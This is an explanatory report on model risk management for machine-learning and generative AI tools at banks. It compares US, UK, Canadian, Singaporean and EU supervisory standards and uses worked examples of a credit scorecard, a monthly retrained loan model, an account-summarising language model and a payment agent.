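# Model risk management for machine-learning tools in finance and audit: training data, versions, access and retraining

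## Model risk management and the standards in force

Model risk management is the set of policies, roles and checks by which a bank or other financial firm finds, limits and monitors the harm its models can do. A model is a method that turns input data into outputs, such as estimates, that people use in decisions. Banks use models for tasks such as deciding who gets a loan, valuing securities and calculating how much capital they must hold against losses. The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out a full framework for managing models in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), before machine learning had spread through lending. Banks now apply the same framework to machine-learning systems, and supervisors in several countries have issued new standards, not all of which are consistent with one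 another.

### A scorecard, wrong and misused

The credit scorecard is the easiest model to start from. It estimates the chance that an applicant will default, here within a year, by adding up a few weighted facts. The weights below are invented, but the form is the usual one:

log-odds of default = −3.5 + 0.7 × (missed payments in the past year) + 2.0 × (debts ÷ annual income) − 0.1 × (years in current job)

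The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of no default. An applicant with one missed payment, debts equal to 40% of income and five years in the job has log-odds of −2.5, or a 7.6% chance of default. A bank that lends only when the chance of default is below 5% refuses the loan.

Suppose the credit bureau leaves a blank when it cannot match an applicant to a payment record, and the bank's software reads the blank as zero missed payments. The same applicant's estimate is now 3.9%, and the bank approves the loan. The model is wrong because its estimate is off by half, even though the formula is sound.

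A bank can also misuse a model. After the bank repairs the software, a manager decides to use the scorecard, which the bank built on personal loans to salaried customers, for small loans to shopkeepers. Years in the current job mean little for someone who owns the shop, and a shopkeeper's income may swing from one quarter to the next, so the answers are unreliable even though every calculation is correct. The Federal Reserve and OCC gave error and misuse as the two main sources of model risk. They pointed out that misuse can also happen without any decision, when a bank leaves the scorecard alone while its customers or the market change.

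Supervisors define the harm from faulty models by its effect on the bank. The two American agencies listed financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. In its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also lists breaches of law. Neither list includes harm to an applicant whom a faulty scorecard wrongly rejects, except to the extent that the rejection causes the bank legal trouble or bad publicity.

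### The lifecycle and who does what

Supervisors describe model management as a lifecycle that runs from the first idea to withdrawal. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), defines the roles involved more fully than the other supervisors' guidance does. The scorecard is simple enough to follow from one role to the next.

The model owner, usually someone in the business unit that wants the scorecard, starts by stating its purpose in writing, including which loans it will cover and how staff will use the result. Under the PRA's scheme, the owner is a single person who is responsible for the model's development, implementation and use. OSFI lets a whole unit hold the role.

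The model developer then gathers records of past loans and their outcomes, and has to show that those borrowers resemble the people to whom the bank will lend. The developer also chooses the method, fits the weights, tests the result on loans held back from the fitting, and writes the documentation. The American agencies wanted that documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and what its limits are. Loan officers, the future model users, can help at this stage because they know things about applicants that are not recorded in any database.

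Validation is a check of the model by people who did not build it. OSFI calls this review, and the person who does it a model reviewer. The reviewer retests the scorecard, questions its assumptions, writes up its weaknesses and recommends whether to approve it. A model approver, often a committee, makes the decision and may approve an imperfect scorecard with conditions, such as a cap on loan size.

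The developers, the owner and the technology staff next move the scorecard into the live system. The blank that the software read as a zero is a deployment fault, because the data reaching the formula were not the data the developer had worked with. OSFI asks firms to make sure that the two sets of data are consistent and to test the model in its live setting. Either step would have a fair chance of catching the error.

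Once the scorecard is in use, the owner arranges the monitoring and the reviewer assesses the results. They compare predicted defaults with actual ones and look at overrides, cases where a loan officer set the score aside. The Federal Reserve and OCC regarded frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model needed revision. When the bank retires the scorecard, it warns everyone who relied on it and checks which other systems used its output. It keeps the old model for a while in case staff need it as a benchmark or as a fallback, an approved model that takes over when the current one fails. OSFI notes that the steps need not come in this order, and they will not for a model that changes often.

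The board and senior management oversee this work, decide how much model risk the bank will accept, and provide the staff. In the UK, the PRA expects the bank to make a specific senior manager accountable for the whole framework. Internal audit checks whether the people responsible for validating the models do it properly, but does not repeat the validation.

The central idea in model risk management is effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve and OCC defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence, and any of these can be missing when the others are present. For example, a validator whose bonus rises with the volume of lending has a reason to overlook faults, and an honest, capable validator may still write a report that nobody acts on. As a practical test of influence,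 the agencies had in mind a record of cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use, because of validation.

They had less confidence in challenges from users. Loan officers and their managers seldom complain about a score that works in their favour, so a scorecard that rates borrowers too highly can go unquestioned while the economy is strong.

### What SR 11-7 asked for and took for granted

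Bankers usually call the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The OCC had earlier issued guidance for examining credit-scoring models in 1997 and a bulletin on validation in 2000. SR 11-7 went beyond validation to cover everything else a bank does with a model. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

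In a 21-page document, the agencies asked banks to develop and use models carefully, validate them, and maintain governance over both. Validation had to cover the soundness of the design, continuing monitoring, and outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Banks were to review every model at least once a year, and to validate material changes and every redevelopment of a model before using the new version. They were also to keep an inventory of all their models, recording each model's purpose, the restrictions on it, the people responsible, the dates of validation, and the period for which the bank expected it to remain valid.

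Nothing in the text restricts the guidance to scorecards. The agencies also considered trading models, and one of their worked cases covers testing value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a trading book could lose. The guidance does not use the term "machine learning". The agencies also did not list their assumptions, so the following is an interpretation of the requirements: several are easy to meet for a scorecard but hard to meet for many other models.

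The agencies' expectations are easier to meet when a model has few inputs and a person can read it. Validators were to assess the choice of variables and analyse its effect on the output, which might take an afternoon for a model with three inputs, or even fifteen. The agencies also wanted the theory and logic behind a design explained and generally supported by published research. A validator can check much of a scorecard's logic by looking at the coefficients, which are the weights in the formula. A coefficient of 0.7 on missed payments means that each further missed payment roughly doubles the odds of default. A minus sign there would be an obvious sign that something had gone wrong.

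The calendar also suits a model that rarely changes. A yearly review, full validation at a fixed interval and an inventory entry for the model's expected life fit a bank that builds a scorecard, uses it for some years and then builds another. The agencies knew that banks adjust their models, and recommended running the adjusted model alongside the original and comparing both with actual outcomes. They also wanted an independent review even of a recalibration, which changes some parameters or the output scale but not the structure. They gave no sign, however, of expecting a bank to do this every month.

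### A loan model that the bank retrains every month

For example, a bank might replace its scorecard with a gradient-boosted model that estimates the chance that a consumer loan will default within 12 months. If the average prediction is 4.0% across 100,000 loans, the model predicts about 4,000 defaults. The bank might retrain the model every month, which means fitting the same kind of model again on newer data.

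Gradient boosting builds a prediction out of decision trees. Each tree is a short run of yes-or-no questions (has the borrower missed a payment? do debts exceed 35% of income?) that ends in a number, and that number nudges the log-odds of default up or down. The algorithm begins with the same prediction for everybody. If 4.0% of the loans in the training data defaulted, the starting log-odds is about −3.18. It then works out where the predictions miss, fits a small tree that corrects part of the miss, and repeats the process, often several hundred times. For a borrower with characteristics x, the result is

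log-odds of default = F₀ + η × (t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + t_M(x))

where F₀ is the starting value, t₁ to t_M are the numbers from the M trees, and η is a small constant that keeps each correction modest.

A developer can give a tree-based model hundreds of inputs, too many for a validator to assess one by one. The model has no coefficient that shows an input's effect, which can depend on the other inputs. A missed payment may matter a great deal for a borrower with heavy debts and hardly at all for one with large savings, and that difference is spread across hundreds of trees. Validators therefore have to rely on measures that estimate how much each input moved a prediction, and on comparison with other models. American agencies now accept this, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that such methods may be more practical for some models than evaluating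 their theory.

Monthly retraining is a bigger problem for the old scheme than either of these. A review each January examines a version that will be replaced by February. SR 11-7 would have called for the bank to validate the loan model twelve times a year if retraining counted as redevelopment, but only for a lighter independent review if it counted as an adjustment. Supervisors still differ over models that update themselves. Outcomes arrive too slowly for either kind of review, because the 12-month window on the first loans scored by the January version closes the following January, by which time twelve newer versions have followed it.

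Credit models may still need retraining because lending conditions change. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that if a credit model reflects changes in underwriting too late, the bank may make costly decisions before the decline in the model's performance becomes apparent.

The same bank has a language model that summarises borrowers' accounts for its staff. The model's output also depends on the prompt, the written instructions it receives with each account, so an employee can change the system's behaviour by rewriting a sentence of the prompt, without retraining the model.

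In a survey published in November 2024 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, 75% of responding firms already used some form of AI and another 10% planned to within three years. The 75% figure covers every kind of AI, so it doesn't show how many firms let a machine-learning model decide on loans. It is also probably too low now, after two more years of rapid growth.

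### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with a 12-page text. The Federal Reserve numbers it SR 26-2, and the OCC announced it in Bulletin 2026-13. At the same time, the OCC withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk and the 1997 credit-scoring guidance.

SR 26-2 has a narrower audience than SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve's 2011 covering letter said should be applied, as appropriate, to every banking organisation it supervised. The three agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are numerous and complex, or if its business goes beyond traditional community banking. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is addressed to all the institutions that the FDIC supervises.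 The OCC had begun to loosen its approach to small banks in October 2025, when it told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models annually.

The current guidance also replaces detailed expectations with principles. The yearly review is gone, and in the Federal Reserve's text the timing of validation depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much the model changes, and practical limits such as the availability of data. Instead of a long list of items, the inventory should now record whatever is sufficient to understand the risks. Validation should still generally come before first use, but an urgent business need can now justify using a model before it is validated, provided that the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers extra controls. In 2011 the agencies excused late validation chiefly where data were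 lacking. Effective challenge is almost unchanged and still depends on expertise, independence and standing.

A rule that ties validation to the pace of change suits the loan model's monthly retraining better than an annual calendar did. But the bank's validators can no longer point to a fixed minimum when the lending business wants to move faster.

The largest change is in how strongly the guidance binds banks. SR 11-7 never had the force of a statute, but it set out what banks should do and what supervisors expected. SR 26-2 states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism is an examiner's formal finding, after an inspection, that the bank has to put something right.

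Under a footnote to the same sentence, the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". "Unsafe or unsound" is an old legal test for enforcement against American banks. If the bank put each month's loan model into use without any check, an examiner could not object merely that this departs from SR 26-2. The examiner would have to argue that the practice endangered the bank, or find a law that the bank had broken. That is a harder case to make, and it is probably harder before the bank has suffered losses than after.

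SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, so it does not cover the language model that summarises accounts. The OCC announced in April 2026 that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

### The standards in December 2026

Supervisors elsewhere have not followed the American move to less detailed guidance. The PRA's principles (SS1/23) took effect in May 2024. OSFI has published the final E-23, which takes effect in May 2027. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026 and gave firms a year before any of them apply (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The EU regulates internal models, which banks use to calculate their own capital requirements, through its Capital Requirements Regulation. The European Central Bank (ECB) explains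 how it applies those rules in a guide that it revised in July 2025. Broadstone (2024), a consultancy, dates the guide to 2018.

| Standard and issuer | Institutions in scope | Legal force | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 (Federal Reserve, OCC, FDIC) | Banks under the three agencies; most relevant above $30 billion in assets | Guidance; no supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone | Issued 17 April 2026 |
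| UK: SS1/23 (PRA) | UK banks, building societies and large investment firms under the PRA that have permission to use internal models for capital | Supervisory expectations | 17 May 2024 |
| Canada: E-23 (OSFI) | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and branches of foreign banks | Guideline setting supervisory expectations | 1 May 2027 |
| Singapore: Guidelines on AI Risk Management (MAS) | All financial institutions | Guidelines setting supervisory expectations | In phases: 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 |
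| EU: Capital Requirements Regulation, with the ECB's guide to internal models | Banks that use internal models for capital; the guide is for those under ECB supervision | The regulation is binding law; the guide is not | Regulation 2014; guide 2018, revised 2025 |

The UK and EU entries both involve permission to use internal models, but they differ in scope. In the UK, once a bank has that permission, the principles cover every model that informs its business decisions, "regardless of technology", in the words of the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) page. They would cover the loan model even if it had nothing to do with capital. Banks without permission are outside the scope, though the PRA invites them to use the principles. In the EU, the rules depend on how a bank uses the model. A bank needs the supervisor's permission before it calculates capital with its own estimates, which is the strictest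 demand in the table, but it does not need that permission for a loan model that only decides who gets credit.

British firms in scope assess themselves against the principles at least once a year and draw up plans to fix any shortfalls. They must be able to show the PRA the assessments and plans on request. They also report to their audit committees on the models behind their published accounts, partly for the benefit of external auditors, who have their own standards. In April 2026, the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) amended the principles to clarify that they "are not conditions for internal model approval". Since 16 April, the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) has also required firms with that approval to assess their management of stress-test models against SS1/23.

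Canada's guideline covers more types of firm than any other standard written for models in general, and OSFI explicitly includes machine learning in its definition of a model. The requirements increase with the institution's size and complexity and with the model's risk, so a small trust company with two scorecards does not need as extensive a model risk framework as a national bank.

Singapore's guidelines are written for AI rather than for models. They cover all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on lifecycle controls and firms' capabilities apply from October 2028. Firms may tailor their approach to their own risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial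 institutions* (2026), and Tan reports that MAS will consult in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance. A bank that uses its account-summarising language model in both New York and Singapore will therefore have a supervisor's guidelines for it in Singapore, but will have only its own judgement to decide what controls the tool needs in New York.

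## What counts as a model and how much control it receives

A bank has to decide whether a system is a model and how much harm it could do before deciding how to check it. Supervisors in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada define a model differently. These differences hardly affect the monthly loan model, but they matter a great deal for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and for agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself and can take actions such as sending a payment.

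### Three definitions

| Standard | The method | What it produces | Limits on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | A "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories | "Quantitative estimates" | Leaves out simple arithmetic, rule-based software with no such theory behind it, and generative and agentic AI |
| SS1/23 (UK) | A quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions | Output, whether quantitative or qualitative | Asks firms to consider model controls for some complex rule-based methods that are not models |
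| E-23 (Canada) | Theoretical, empirical or judgmental assumptions, or statistical techniques, "including AI/ML methods" | "Results" | Excludes no technology, but reserves full control for models with more than negligible risk |

In 2026, the American agencies added the word "complex" to their definition of a model. Their 2011 definition had almost the same wording as the PRA's current one, except that it required a quantitative output. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, describes the new definition as narrower. The agencies do not explain how complex a method has to be, so a bank could argue about whether a three-input credit scorecard counts. Calculating the score looks like the simple arithmetic that the agencies exclude, but a statistician fitted the weights to past loans, so the design rests on statistical theory. A bank would therefore be taking a risk if it stopped validating its scorecard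 because of this change.

In the UK, a model's complexity affects how much control it needs, but not whether it counts as a model. Under SS1/23, a bank may apply lighter controls to a simple model.

The phrase "quantitative estimates" separates the bank's two machine-learning systems. The loan model produces a number, the chance of default. The language model produces a paragraph about a borrower's account, and nobody at the bank uses the numbers the model computed to write it. When the PRA consulted on its definition, several firms asked why it was wider than the American one. The PRA answered that it wanted to cover machine learning with qualitative output, such as systems that recommend products to customers.

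OSFI's definition does not contain the word "quantitative". It also explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods, so a system can count as a model even if its designers didn't start from economic or financial theory. When firms said the definition was too broad, OSFI replied that the breadth was deliberate. To keep the work manageable, OSFI has each firm identify all its models and then lets it exempt those with negligible risk from the full requirements.

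OSFI also divides a model into three components: the input data, the processing, and the presentation of results to the people who need them. Presentation is easy to overlook. Under this definition, if a credit officer's screen shows last month's score next to this month's application, the fault is in the model, even though the data and processing are sound.

### Five systems under the three definitions

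The supervisors have not ruled on most of the systems below, so several answers are interpretations of their wording. The UK answers apply only to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate regulatory capital.

| System | SR 26-2 | SS1/23 | E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet sum of loan balances | Not a model | Not a model; ordinary documented controls | Probably not a model, and negligible risk in any case |
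| Rule-based fraud filter | Not a model, unless statistical, economic or financial theory lies behind the rules | Usually not a model; the bank considers model controls if the filter is complex and important | Probably a model |
| Monthly loan model | Model | Model | Model |
| Language model that summarises accounts for a credit officer | Out of scope | Model | Model; the bank decides how risky |
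| Agent that can start payments | Out of scope | Probably a model, at least in the part that decides | Model; its autonomy counts towards a higher rating |

A sum in a spreadsheet is the easiest case to classify. It uses no theory, and its result is either right or wrong, whereas the PRA describes a model's output as inherently uncertain. The American agencies exclude simple arithmetic from their definition of a model, but they don't exclude spreadsheets as such. If an analyst adds a column projecting next year's losses from an assumed rise in unemployment, the same sheet now contains an estimate that depends on an economic assumption, and the bank has to reassess whether it is a model.

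A fraud filter might block any card payment above $2,000 to a foreign merchant the customer has never paid before. The filter is deterministic, meaning that the same payment always gets the same result. If the fraud team chose $2,000 from experience, the filter falls under the American exclusion for rule-based software. If an analyst chose the figure by fitting it to past frauds, statistical theory arguably underlies the rule and the filter may be a model, even though it blocks the same payments. The distinction matters less in Canada, because OSFI's definition includes judgmental assumptions, which cover a threshold chosen from experience.

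A real filter may have hundreds of interacting rules. The PRA says firms should consider applying the relevant parts of the model framework to rule-based methods that are complex and have a material bearing on business decisions. Several firms objected that this could cover methods that nobody normally calls models. The PRA kept the provision and gave electronic trading systems and financial-crime systems as examples. In April 2026, by contrast, the American agencies withdrew a 2021 statement on model risk management for systems that banks use to detect money laundering.

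Canadian firms asked OSFI whether low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, could be exempt from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI gave no general exemption and left firms to judge the risk in context. An omission from a language model's summary of a staff meeting is a nuisance, but if the same model summarises a borrower's account and leaves out two missed payments, the credit officer may approve a loan that the bank should refuse.

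All three definitions describe something that turns data into an answer, so none suits the payment agent well. The agent reads an invoice, classifies it as genuine and then sends the money. A validator can treat the classification as a model output and measure how often it is wrong, but that would not settle whether the agent should be able to pay $500 or $5 million, or who can stop it.

### What the American exclusion leaves in place

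In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They added in the same footnote that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The law still applies, including the agencies' power to act against unsafe or unsound practices.

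The bank may still end up testing a model that the footnote excludes. Suppose it uses a language model to extract each applicant's income from payslips, and the loan model takes that income as an input. The guidance covers the loan model but not the language model. However, it treats the quality of inputs as part of a model's risk, so the people validating the loan model have good reason to check the extracted incomes, which means testing the language model, at least for this use.

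In April, the agencies promised a request for information on AI, which would let banks and others comment before any further guidance. In June, the consultancy Protiviti (2026) still described the request as forthcoming. In September, PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reported that generative AI remained outside the federal guidance on model risk.

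### The states' playbook and the OCC's framework

Examiners still have to inspect banks that use these tools, and two groups of supervisors have given them something to work from.

In September 2026, the umbrella group of the state banking agencies published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI, including generative AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). About 79% of US banks are under state supervision, according to Pape, but most of the largest banks hold national charters, so the playbook reaches a smaller share of the country's lending. Still, a state examiner can now ask a small bank a prepared set of questions about its account summaries, even though SR 26-2 excludes the tool that produces them and was written mainly for larger banks.

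For national banks, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled with the current administration's name for AI, followed on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54. The bulletin presents a framework for examiners, and the OCC states that it creates no expectations for banks and no enforceable standards. Banks may still use it to prepare for questions their examiners may ask. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even when it is not legally binding.

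Because the OCC's model risk guidance already covers other kinds of AI, the OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. It therefore deals mainly with the tools that SR 26-2 left out. The OCC expects to revise it regularly. (Its staff also used AI to help prepare the document, which a person then reviewed, edited and approved.)

The framework has sixteen components, including privacy and vendor risk, but it departs most from the older guidance in how it classifies systems. A bank may grade a system by the potential consequences of its failure, the degree of human oversight, and the transfer of agency, meaning how much of the deciding and acting the bank has handed over to the system. The grade does not depend on technical sophistication, so in the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a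 sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

The OCC's scheme can reverse the order of the definitions. A short script that pays every invoice below $10,000 is not a model under SR 26-2 because it applies no theory. But the script could rank above the language model that writes account summaries in the OCC's scheme, because it moves money without anyone checking the payment first. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors a bank could weigh, including whether it can reverse the action, how sensitive the data are, and what permissions the system has.

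The OCC distinguishes two forms of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, as when a credit officer compares each summary with the account. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene. Monitoring is of little use for the payment agent if the money has left the bank before anyone reads the alert, so the OCC refers to the practical ability to intervene as well as the authority to do so.

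The OCC's position on model risk management is looser than SR 26-2. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, some model risk management principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the consequences of the use, how quickly the system changes, its non-determinism (the same input can give different outputs) and its dependence on outside suppliers.

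Independence is the surprising item on that list, because effective challenge depends on it. A bank could use the passage to justify weaker independent checks on an agent just because the supplier updates it often. But elsewhere in the framework, the OCC suggests more independent validation for uses with more serious consequences, so an examiner would have grounds to question such a bank.

The OCC also tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and does not require banks to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. If a faulty AI-generated summary contributes to a bad loan, the loss is a credit loss, and the bank should manage the risk of such errors through its existing processes.

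### Whether the exclusion makes sense

The agencies gave the speed of progress as their reason, and it has some appeal. SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, but detailed guidance on the language models of early 2026 would already look old. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) reads the agencies as signalling that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but insists that banks still have to face the risks.

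This argument from the speed of change is weak because SR 26-2 contains very little that could go out of date. The agencies ask a bank to state a model's purpose, test it, have someone independent criticise it, and monitor its performance. Those principles apply to new language models as easily as to older ones. Rapid change would be a good argument against a long list of technical tests, but the agencies had just removed most of the detail from their guidance.

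A better argument for the exclusion is that summaries are hard to validate. Outcomes analysis works for the loan model because the bank can count the defaults a year later, but no comparable event shows whether a summary was good. Two runs on the same account can also produce different summaries, and the supplier may change the language model between them. An examiner who asked for the usual validation report might get one that met the guidance's formal requirements but gave little evidence of the summaries' quality.

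Validators can still test a summary by comparing it with the account. Suppose they check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find none that omits a missed payment. If the true omission rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 1%. This result holds only for the version they tested and for accounts like those in the sample, but retraining limits the evidence on the loan model in the same way. The methods need to change for generative AI, and SR 26-2 already lets banks vary their methods from model to model.

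Critics of the exclusion, including attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September 2026, worry that the clearest standard no longer covers the riskiest tools. An agent that sends payments may lose money much faster than a scorecard, yet the three agencies have joint guidance on managing scorecards but not agents. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that the attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year.

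Defenders of the exclusion can reply that excluding a tool from SR 26-2 matters less than it seems to, because departing from the guidance does not in itself bring supervisory criticism. Examiners can also use their existing tools, which Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* can help them make sure that these systems operate safely.

This reply answers the claim that agents are now unsupervised, but it does not help a bank validator who wants to delay a payment agent until someone has tested it. For the loan model, the validator can cite a text in which all three agencies describe validation before first use as the general practice. For the agent, the validator can cite the OCC's framework, but the OCC says it does not expect banks to follow it. The bank has to settle the matter in its own policy, which the people who want the agent in use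 may help write.

Canada and the UK kept these systems in scope. OSFI told firms that its principles do not vary with the algorithm, and its *Backgrounder* adds that the guideline prohibits no modelling approach. A Canadian bank may therefore use a payment agent, but it must identify, rate and control the agent like other models of similar risk. The PRA does not exclude generative AI either. When it asked in its consultation whether its principles were sufficient for AI and machine learning, the 11 respondents who answered in writing broadly agreed that they were.

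That support is weaker evidence than it looks, because the consultation dates from 2022, when banks had little experience with language models and even less with agents. The firms were mostly judging whether the principles would work for systems like the loan model. There is no evidence yet of how Canada's E-23 works in practice, because it does not take effect until May 2027. But both supervisors have written general standards that cover generative AI without specifying how to test it, so the technology's rapid change alone does not force a supervisor to exclude it from a standard.

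### Risk tiers

Giving every model the same treatment would be unworkable under a broad definition, so banks sort their models into risk tiers that determine how much documentation, review and monitoring each one gets. Under OSFI's guideline, the tier also determines how senior the approving person or committee must be, and how often the bank reconsiders the tier.

The PRA expects a model's tier to reflect its materiality and complexity. Materiality covers size, such as the value of the loans or the number of customers it affects, and the importance of the decisions it informs. If the loan model scores 100,000 loans averaging $8,000, it affects $800 million of lending. Complexity covers the data, the method and how hard the model is to implement correctly. For newer technology, a bank may also consider how easily people can understand the model and whether its data or design could introduce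 bias. Seven firms complained that the PRA's draft asked for too many factors. The PRA kept complexity as a requirement but let firms choose the factors that suit the model.

The Federal Reserve's text uses similar factors. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning its weight in the bank's business decisions. The bank then considers the model's inherent risk, which grows with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to identify it and watch for conditions that would make it material.

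How a bank combines the factors in a model's rating can matter as much as which factors it uses. If a bank scores materiality and complexity from 1 to 3 and adds them, the loan model scores 3 on both, for a total of 6. An old scorecard kept as a fallback for the same loans scores 3 for materiality and 1 for complexity, for a total of 4. A language model that drafts marketing emails also totals 4, with 1 for materiality and 3 for complexity. The bank would review the scorecard and the language model equally closely, although the scorecard could misjudge every applicant and the language model would more likely produce a badly worded email.

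This is one plausible reason for a complaint, recorded in the June 2026 minutes of the AI Consortium, that generative systems receive a high-risk grade almost by default. The Consortium is a forum in which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority discuss AI with firms. The PRA's general remarks on model risk would encourage a bank to grade generative systems this way. They associate higher risk with models that are hard to explain in plain terms, have outputs that are hard to anticipate, use unstructured data, or produce results that are hard to repeat. A language model may have all of these properties whether its task is important, such as summarising borrowers' accounts, or trivial.

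Validators have limited time, so a bank that gives its fullest review to dozens of harmless drafting tools will have less time for the loan model. The OCC's emphasis on consequences would avoid this. So would OSFI's negligible-risk tier, for which a bank needs a robust process to approve and track exemptions. The PRA's principles allow a similar result if the bank gives materiality enough weight. Caution may still be reasonable while a bank is learning how a drafting tool fails.

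The supervisors also differ over whether controls should lower a model's risk rating. OSFI wants the rating to reflect inherent risk, the risk before the bank adds any controls, so good monitoring does not lower the rating of a Canadian loan model. The OCC's framework lets a bank consider human oversight when it classifies a system. A tool whose summaries a credit officer checks against the account could then rank lower than one whose summaries go straight into a lending decision. OSFI partly accounts for human oversight by including a model's autonomy in its rating.

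OSFI's approach is safer where the control depends on people's attention. An officer who reads forty summaries a day and finds no mistakes in the first month may stop checking the summaries against the accounts. If the bank set the tier assuming the officer would check, the tier is now too low, and no change in the system will alert anyone.

Someone other than the model's owner should therefore check the rating. The PRA expects an independent reassessment of each model's tier during validation and a periodic review of the whole tiering method. OSFI expects a firm to reconsider a rating after events such as a fall in the model's performance or a material change in its use, data or infrastructure. The language model that drafts marketing emails would need a new rating as soon as someone in the lending department began to use it for summaries.

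### What the inventory is for

A bank needs an inventory of its models to apply its tiers, because validators cannot review a model they do not know exists. The PRA also wants the inventory to show how models depend on one another. If the loan model, a pricing model and a model of expected losses all use the same income figure from a credit bureau, a change at the bureau can disrupt all three on the same day, even though each model's validation report might describe the dependence as minor.

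OSFI expects firms to look for models, for instance by surveying the whole institution, and to give each new one a provisional risk rating. Models with more than negligible risk go into the inventory. For the rest, the firm keeps a shorter record to show later why it left them out. OSFI also wants firms to keep recently retired models in the inventory for a reasonable period.

Generative AI tools are harder to inventory because employees can start using one without asking anyone to build or buy it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank has an auditable inventory of every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and personal accounts on work devices. A rule against unapproved tools does not produce that inventory. A credit officer who pastes account details into a personal chatbot gets much the same summary as the bank's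 own system would provide, but the chatbot has no assigned owner, risk tier or version record.

Generative tools are not models under SR 26-2, so an American bank can leave them out of its model inventory, but the OCC's framework describes a complete inventory of AI uses as a possible support for governance. Some banks may keep two registers, which would put the payslip reader and the loan model that depends on it in different places. The bank would then have to link the entries to see the dependence.

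Even a single register can list a model in the wrong tier. In 2025 the PRA reviewed how firms govern their AI models, discussed the subject with 21 of them, and found inconsistencies between tiering policies and inventories. Suppose the bank's policy puts any gradient-boosted credit model in the top tier, but the inventory still lists the loan model in the old scorecard's middle tier. Validators who plan their year from the inventory will review the model too rarely, while a board member who has read only the policy will believe it gets the bank's strictest treatment.

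## Documenting the training data

Under OSFI's guideline, each model's inventory entry describes its data sources. An entry such as "loan records and credit bureau file" is too vague for a validator, who also needs to know which loans the bank used, when it extracted the records, and what it did to the figures before fitting the model. These details matter more for the monthly loan model than for the old scorecard, because a person chose the scorecard's three inputs, whereas gradient boosting will use any pattern it finds in hundreds of inputs, including one that a data error created. OSFI similarly warns that machine-learning models can easily reproduce unwarranted relationships in their data.

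### What supervisors ask for

E-23 lists five properties that a model's development data should have. The data should be accurate, which for OSFI means free from material errors, with any biases understood and managed. It should be representative of the people on whom the bank will use the model, and compliant with the law and the bank's own rules on privacy and data ethics. It should be traceable, with documented lineage, which is a record of where the data came from and every transformation applied to it. It should also be timely, so the bank has to update it often enough.

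Timeliness is a problem for the loan model because outcomes take 12 months to arrive. Even a newly trained version learns from loans that are at least a year old, however often the model is retrained. The developers could instead train the model to predict an earlier sign of trouble, such as a missed payment in the first three months. The missed payment would be proxy data, which stand in for something the bank cannot yet observe.

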